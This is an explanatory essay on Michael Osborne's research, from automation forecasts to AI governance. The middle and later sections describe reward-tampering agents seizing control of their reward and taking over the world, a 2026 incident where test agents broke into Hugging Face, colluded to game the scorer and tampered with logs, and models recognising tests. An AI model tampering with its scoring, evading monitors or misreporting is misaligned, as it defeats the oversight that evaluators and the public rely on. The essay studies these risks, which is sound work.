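The comparison shows that the 2013 probabilities were a poor guide to employment in the years that followed, and added little to the theory they were supposed to replace. It doesn't refute the claim about what machines can do, because five years is a short time and a job can be automatable long before anyone automates it.

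Some of the low scores now look more doubtful than the high ones. Application software developers scored 0.042 and writers 0.038, mainly because their work requires originality. Frey and Osborne had suggested in the same paper that algorithms might eventually learn to write programs and outperform human programmers. AI agents now write and test software, so originality has protected this work much less than the classifier implied.

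### Governments and later research

The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects* lists the study's uses in government. Oxford wrote it for a national assessment of research, so it had every reason to make the influence look large, but the uses are specific:

- **United States:** President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers matched the probabilities to hourly wages and used the result to argue for more training and education.
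- **Britain:** The Taylor Review of working practices (2017) cited the study, and the government's Good Work Plan followed in 2018. The Bank of England's chief economist used the method in a 2015 speech to estimate that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk.
- **Germany:** The labour ministry had the study applied to German workers and cited it in a 2016 white paper on the future of work.

The German version already took account of individual workers' activities, and Arntz and her colleagues describe it as their own earlier study. The ministry therefore received the method and the main criticism of it together. Elsewhere the 2013 study mostly supported policies such as retraining, which governments might well have adopted anyway. Its effect on public debate is easier to see. A BBC page that let people look up their own occupation had 1.3 million views on its first day.

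The academic version, *The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2016), appeared online in September 2016 and in a 2017 journal volume. It made only minor changes to the 2013 paper.

According to the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), the paper also led to the school's Programme on the Future of Work, which the bank Citi supported. Osborne co-directed the Programme on Technology and Employment, apparently the same programme under an earlier name. She and Frey wrote a report for Citi on innovation and employment, *Technology at Work* (Frey and Osborne, 2015).

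Her next large study, *The Future of Skills* (Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues, 2017), dealt with several of the first study's omissions. Osborne wrote it with three co-authors, and the education company Pearson and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published it. Like the 2013 paper, it combined expert judgments with machine learning, but it examined which occupations would grow or shrink by 2030 given ageing, globalisation, urbanisation and the green economy as well as automation.

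Big Change's *Future of Skills* estimated that about a tenth of workers were in occupations likely to grow as a share of the workforce, and about a fifth were in occupations likely to shrink. Education and health care were likely to grow, and some low-skilled jobs in construction and agriculture looked safer than earlier studies had assumed. An occupation can be automatable and still grow, as personal care aides did, so the one-fifth figure does not correct the 2013 study's 47%.

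### Generative AI and wages

Frey and Osborne returned to their original question in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*, written in 2023 after ChatGPT's release. They did not publish a new headline figure. The Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets* sets out their main conclusions.

The biggest change concerns social skills. In 2013 Frey and Osborne thought computers would struggle with social tasks even in plain text, because chatbots still failed to pass for human. Ten years later they concluded that AI might replace people in many virtual settings, and that a task someone can do remotely is potentially automatable. They now expected in-person contact and long-standing relationships to protect jobs. A telephone salesperson is therefore more exposed than someone who has dealt with the same clients face to face for years.

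They also gave more weight to the consequences of mistakes. Generative AI can produce false information that sounds confident, so they expected firms to have a person check its output and to use it where errors do little harm, such as in customer service. Osborne thought it less likely to be used for driving, where "we can't accept mistakes". In 2013 the two had written that truck driving would soon be automated. The positions are compatible, since purpose-built driving systems don't have to rely on generative AI, but the later one is more cautious.

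Frey told Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, that generative AI still needed a human in the loop and was better suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". He was describing GPT-4-generation systems. Today's agents can finish long software tasks with little supervision, so the need for a human in the loop has already weakened in at least one large occupation.

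The reappraisal also shifted attention from the number of jobs to their pay. If AI turns a poor writer into an average one, more people can do the work, and competition may push down wages even if nobody loses a job. Osborne's main example is Uber, which made it easier to become a driver. She estimates that taxi drivers' incomes fell by about 10% as a result, and says their work also became less secure. She had raised the concern about pay before ChatGPT, telling a House of Commons committee in 2016 that new occupations "might not be sufficiently well paid" to replace those lost to automation.

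She also says that the average worker waited 60 years for a pay rise during the Industrial Revolution. Historians disagree about this, as the 2013 paper acknowledged. It cited one estimate that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century and another that they nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850.

The employment figures for 2013 to 2018 are too early to test this. A test needs pay and employment data from 2023 onwards for the occupations most exposed to generative AI. If she is right, pay and job security should get worse while the number of workers holds steady or rises, as more people become able to do the job. If employment falls first, perhaps because firms stop hiring beginners, and pay holds up for those who remain, the number of jobs was the more urgent concern.

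## Why does she think advanced AI is dangerous, and what does she propose?

As well as worrying about AI's effect on pay, Osborne calls it "a real existential threat" in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity. She writes that, as an AI researcher, she has a duty to address it. The most detailed argument she has co-authored about the danger is *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, which AI Magazine published in 2022. Its lead author was Michael Cohen, then her doctoral student. The second author, Marcus Hutter, is known for a mathematical theory of ideal learning agents and had already co-written *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

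### The box and the camera

The 2022 paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent is trained to take actions that increase a numerical signal called the reward. The agent learns how its actions affect future rewards and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

Cohen and Hutter explain the paper's main example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number that the camera records. The box is always right, so a badly chosen goal can't be the cause of what follows.

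The agent has two ways to explain its past rewards. They may have matched the number on the box, or they may have matched the number that the camera saw. As long as nothing has come between the two, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, and Bayes's rule leaves their relative odds where they started:

P(camera | data) ÷ P(box | data) = P(camera) ÷ P(box)

More data of the same kind will never settle the matter, but the agent can settle it with an experiment, by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis.

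Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how long the agent has left. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps to go and earns 0.6 per step by improving the world. If the camera hypothesis is right, it could earn 1 per step by showing the camera a piece of paper with a 1 on it. If the box hypothesis is right, that trick earns nothing. A test takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing either. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p, its expected totals are

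improving the world without a test: 0.6 × 1,000 = 600

testing first: 990p + 0.6 × 990 × (1 − p) = 594 + 396p

Testing is better once p exceeds about 1.5%, though above about 98% the agent does better still by trying the trick without testing first. With only twelve steps left, a test would leave two steps in which to earn anything, so the agent should keep working instead.

An agent that has confirmed the camera hypothesis acts only to control what the camera sees. A sheet of paper wouldn't work for long, because people would remove it and switch the agent off. The agent therefore has a reason to stop people from interfering, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from people, asteroids and cosmic rays. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with humanity for every joule on Earth and win. The same argument applies without a magic box. In the University of Oxford's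 *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent is rewarded when a camera detects a human smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

### Six assumptions

Cohen went through the paper's assumptions in a long interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
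2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of finding things out.
3. It has no overwhelming built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to it would let it take over the world, and it is advanced enough to find one.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions are enough for tampering, and the last two make the tampering catastrophic. The argument for catastrophe needs all six. Even if each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 53%.

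The assumptions about bias and about taking over the world seem to me the natural ones to challenge, and Cohen challenged them first. He said a chess program would probably not satisfy the bias assumption, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that scores the game. It would also struggle to run an experiment with pawn moves. The bias assumption is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers.

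Cohen uses the list as a guide to safer designs. An agent that optimizes only for the next hour's reward has little to gain from experiments. An agent sealed in a room with its operator has no way to take over the world if its goals don't extend past the moment the door opens. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, so it avoids drastic new actions. A program that imitates people should be no more inclined to seize power than they are. In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter also raised the possibility of banning agents that use a lot of computing power to plan far ahead while operating among people.

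Osborne was less hopeful about using some agents to guard others. If the guards also learned from reward, a more advanced agent could offer them maximum reward forever for standing aside, and they would have no reason to refuse.

### Do trained agents want reward?

The strongest objection concerns a step that comes before any of the six assumptions. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever processes led it to do so, such as recognising trash and putting it away. The robot need not acquire any goal about the reward itself, and without one, its goals don't depend on whether the reward follows a box or a camera. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, though few people try to have as many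 as possible.

Cohen replied in the Hear This Idea interview that an agent playing one unfamiliar video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it is supposed to achieve. Whatever that observation is called, the agent can tamper with it. He also doubted that an agent could become far better than any person at gaining reward without trying to. He said evolution is slow and works only through real lives, so people have not adapted to sperm banks, whereas a training program with a model of the world could try out such situations in advance.

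This is a good reply for agents that discover their goals as they go along, but a weaker one for an agent that picks up a fixed goal in training and then pursues it competently. Cohen would say that such an agent has an enormous bias towards one hypothesis about reward, so it falls outside the paper's assumptions. The disagreement is then about what training produces, which a thought experiment can't settle. An agent with a fixed goal could still be dangerous for other reasons.

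### Agents that studied their scorer

Some evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

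OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but METR's investigation suggested that they did it to understand how the scorer worked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog, adds that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

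The incident closely resembles the case of the box and the camera. Solving the exercises and satisfying the scorer normally go together, and the agents put great effort into separating them. Many also cooperated, as Cohen would expect, although *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. The incident supports the claim that capable agents will investigate how people score them and interfere with the scoring if they can.

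It doesn't show that they valued reward for its own sake. A test score is not necessarily a training reward, and on Turner's account the same behaviour could be a habit that training had reinforced. METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them, which would bear directly on this dispute. The findings also don't describe an attempt to secure a high score forever, which is the step that makes the paper's agent lethal.

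The incident went against Cohen's expectations in one respect. He had doubted that the argument would apply to agents too weak to take over the world, because people would switch them off as soon as they did anything that looked bad. These agents tampered anyway. This is somewhat reassuring because people can catch reckless agents, but it also means that tampering can start long before an agent resembles the rational planner in the paper.

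### Evidence to Parliament

Osborne and Cohen took the argument to Parliament on 25 January 2023, as the first witnesses in an inquiry into the governance of AI. The transcript, House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), shows that Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI "could kill everyone" and compared it to a dog that finds the treat cupboard and no longer needs to obey. Mumby (2023), in *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI*, mistakenly credits Osborne with the comparison.

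Osborne told a different story about a dog. She said that in Paris in 1908, people gave a dog steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and it began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. She used the story to argue that AI pursues "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". A better rule for handing out steak might have fixed the problem in Paris, but Cohen's example is more worrying because no rule about treats helps once the dog can get them from the cupboard itself.

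She endorsed everything Cohen had said. When asked, she said his bleak scenario was realistic, because AI is an attempt to capture what allowed humans to transform the Earth, and could threaten us as we had threatened the dodo. She thought AI might match or far exceed human abilities this century, but not immediately.

Her main concern was competition. She described AI as "literally an arms race", since it has military uses, and said that technology firms were also throwing caution aside. Her example was Google, which had said it would reconsider how much risk to accept because of pressure from OpenAI. She wanted governments to adopt the precautionary principle and play for time, and took some hope from several decades of controls on nuclear weapons. (Mind Foundry, her own company, has a defence business, though it is tiny beside the rivals she had in mind.)

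Cohen thought the game theory was simple. If everyone knew that a button on Mars marked "geopolitical dominance" would actually kill everyone, nobody would race to press it. The difficulty is convincing everyone of the danger. Stephen Metcalfe, one of the MPs, had just called Cohen's account of an AI escaping control unrealistic.

The two witnesses also differed over what to regulate, though neither remarked on it. Osborne wanted to judge each application on its merits, with overarching principles, and warned against letting firms escape the rules by having a person rubber-stamp an AI's decisions. She first said that police use of facial recognition should be outlawed, then, when an MP pressed her, that the government should at least consider a ban. She was happier with Mind Foundry's work for the Scottish police, which extracts relevant text from case reports. Cohen wanted to regulate a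 class of algorithms: agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. Rules for specific applications suit biased policing software better than Cohen's agent, which could be dangerous in almost any application. A government worried about both problems would need both kinds of rule.

### Who should control AI

The same year, according to her University of Oxford profile, Osborne signed open letters against the rapid, unregulated pace of change at the largest technology firms. The profile does not name the letters. She wants democratic societies to steer AI, and says she would direct funding to forms of AI that serve citizens rather than the commercial interests of a few opaque companies. One of her fears is a gradual loss of control, in which corporations become more powerful and AI systems take over decisions at the expense of people's rights and dignity. This is very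 different from the sudden takeover in the 2022 paper and does not depend on that paper's assumptions about reward.

Other dangers she describes could come from ordinary misuse or carelessness alone. She cites the Dutch tax authorities' use of algorithms to prosecute benefits claimants as an example of how biased decisions can harm people who are already marginalised. Criminals could clone a child's voice from social media and ring the parents to ask for money. In the most extreme cases, someone could use AI to design an exceptionally lethal virus, or a government could build it into nuclear command and control. She also worries about conflict over Taiwan, which makes most of the chips used to develop AI. She takes little comfort from humanity having survived 60 years with nuclear weapons, because the weapons still exist.

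Osborne and Robert Trager, a scholar of international relations, launched the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative to work on regulatory and political responses to such harms. Osborne contributes expertise in machine learning. Her more recent proposals draw directly on that expertise, because she now thinks governments and companies lack reliable evidence about the systems they are trying to govern.

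### The Bayesian Governance Lab

Osborne founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford to work on that problem. In her Future of Life Institute statement, she complains that people make important decisions based on single scores from fixed benchmarks, without accounting for how uncertain the scores are or when they stop being valid. She and Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, again called for better measurement in *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), describing the need as urgent. Others share her complaint about benchmarks. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that benchmarks miss how models "perform for the test" and that oversight should proceed through inquiry instead.

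She proposes instead to infer an AI system's abilities and revise the estimate whenever evidence arrives. She is most interested in whether AI is beginning to speed up the research that produces its successors, and how soon anyone could tell. Her work on changepoints is relevant, but it suggests that a method can recognise an abrupt acceleration only after some data from the new regime have come in. If progress is fast enough, even a short delay could be dangerous. There are also no past cases of runaway self-improvement to learn from, so the estimate will depend heavily on the prior.

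The lab's approach to testing borrows from Bayesian optimisation. The evaluator chooses the next test for what it is likely to reveal at a given cost. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. On an easy test that 99% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones would pass, a pass raises that estimate only to 32%. On a harder test that 70% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones would pass, a pass raises it to 86% and a failure lowers it to 12%, so the harder test could be worth many times the price of the easy one.

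Osborne also wants safety claims to include their assumptions and an expiry date, since a claim about a model becomes less reliable every time the developer updates the model. This matters for the "if-then" commitments in companies' safety policies, under which a company promises certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. If the monitoring doesn't detect that a model has reached that level, the promise never takes effect. She also wants people to be able to question the monitoring systems and safely overrule them.

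### When models recognise tests

All of this depends on whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. Osborne lists as an open question whether it does "even in principle" when the model detects that it is being tested.

Passing safety tests is weaker evidence that a model is safe if an unsafe model could recognise the tests. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to misbehave in one task out of ten, except when it recognises a test. The model then passes 100 independent tests. If an unsafe model couldn't recognise tests, it would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing them all, so the evaluator can be almost certain that the model is safe. If an unsafe model would recognise nine tests out of ten, that chance rises to 37%, and the probability that the model is unsafe is still 27%. If it would recognise every test, the 100 passes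 provide no evidence of safety, and the probability stays at 50%.

Like the agent with the box and the camera, the evaluator then has two hypotheses that fit all the data. Telling them apart again requires an experiment in which they predict different results. That could mean tests that a model can't distinguish from real work, or careful monitoring of real work. Monitoring works for frequent, minor failures but doesn't help with a disaster that happens once.

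In 2023, Cohen told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that for something truly catastrophic, "running it through a bunch of tests is not going to ...". Osborne endorsed his evidence minutes later, and her lab is in effect trying to find out to what extent better tests can prove him wrong.

The Hugging Face incident offers her some encouragement, because tests can evidently still catch some bad behaviour, even if a clean result is weak evidence of good behaviour. The agents were trying to influence a scorer, so they must have had some idea that they were in a test, and they misbehaved anyway. But noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An evaluator who updates on false records will reach false conclusions, however good the mathematics, so any safety claim of the kind Osborne wants would have to include the assumption that the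 logs are genuine.
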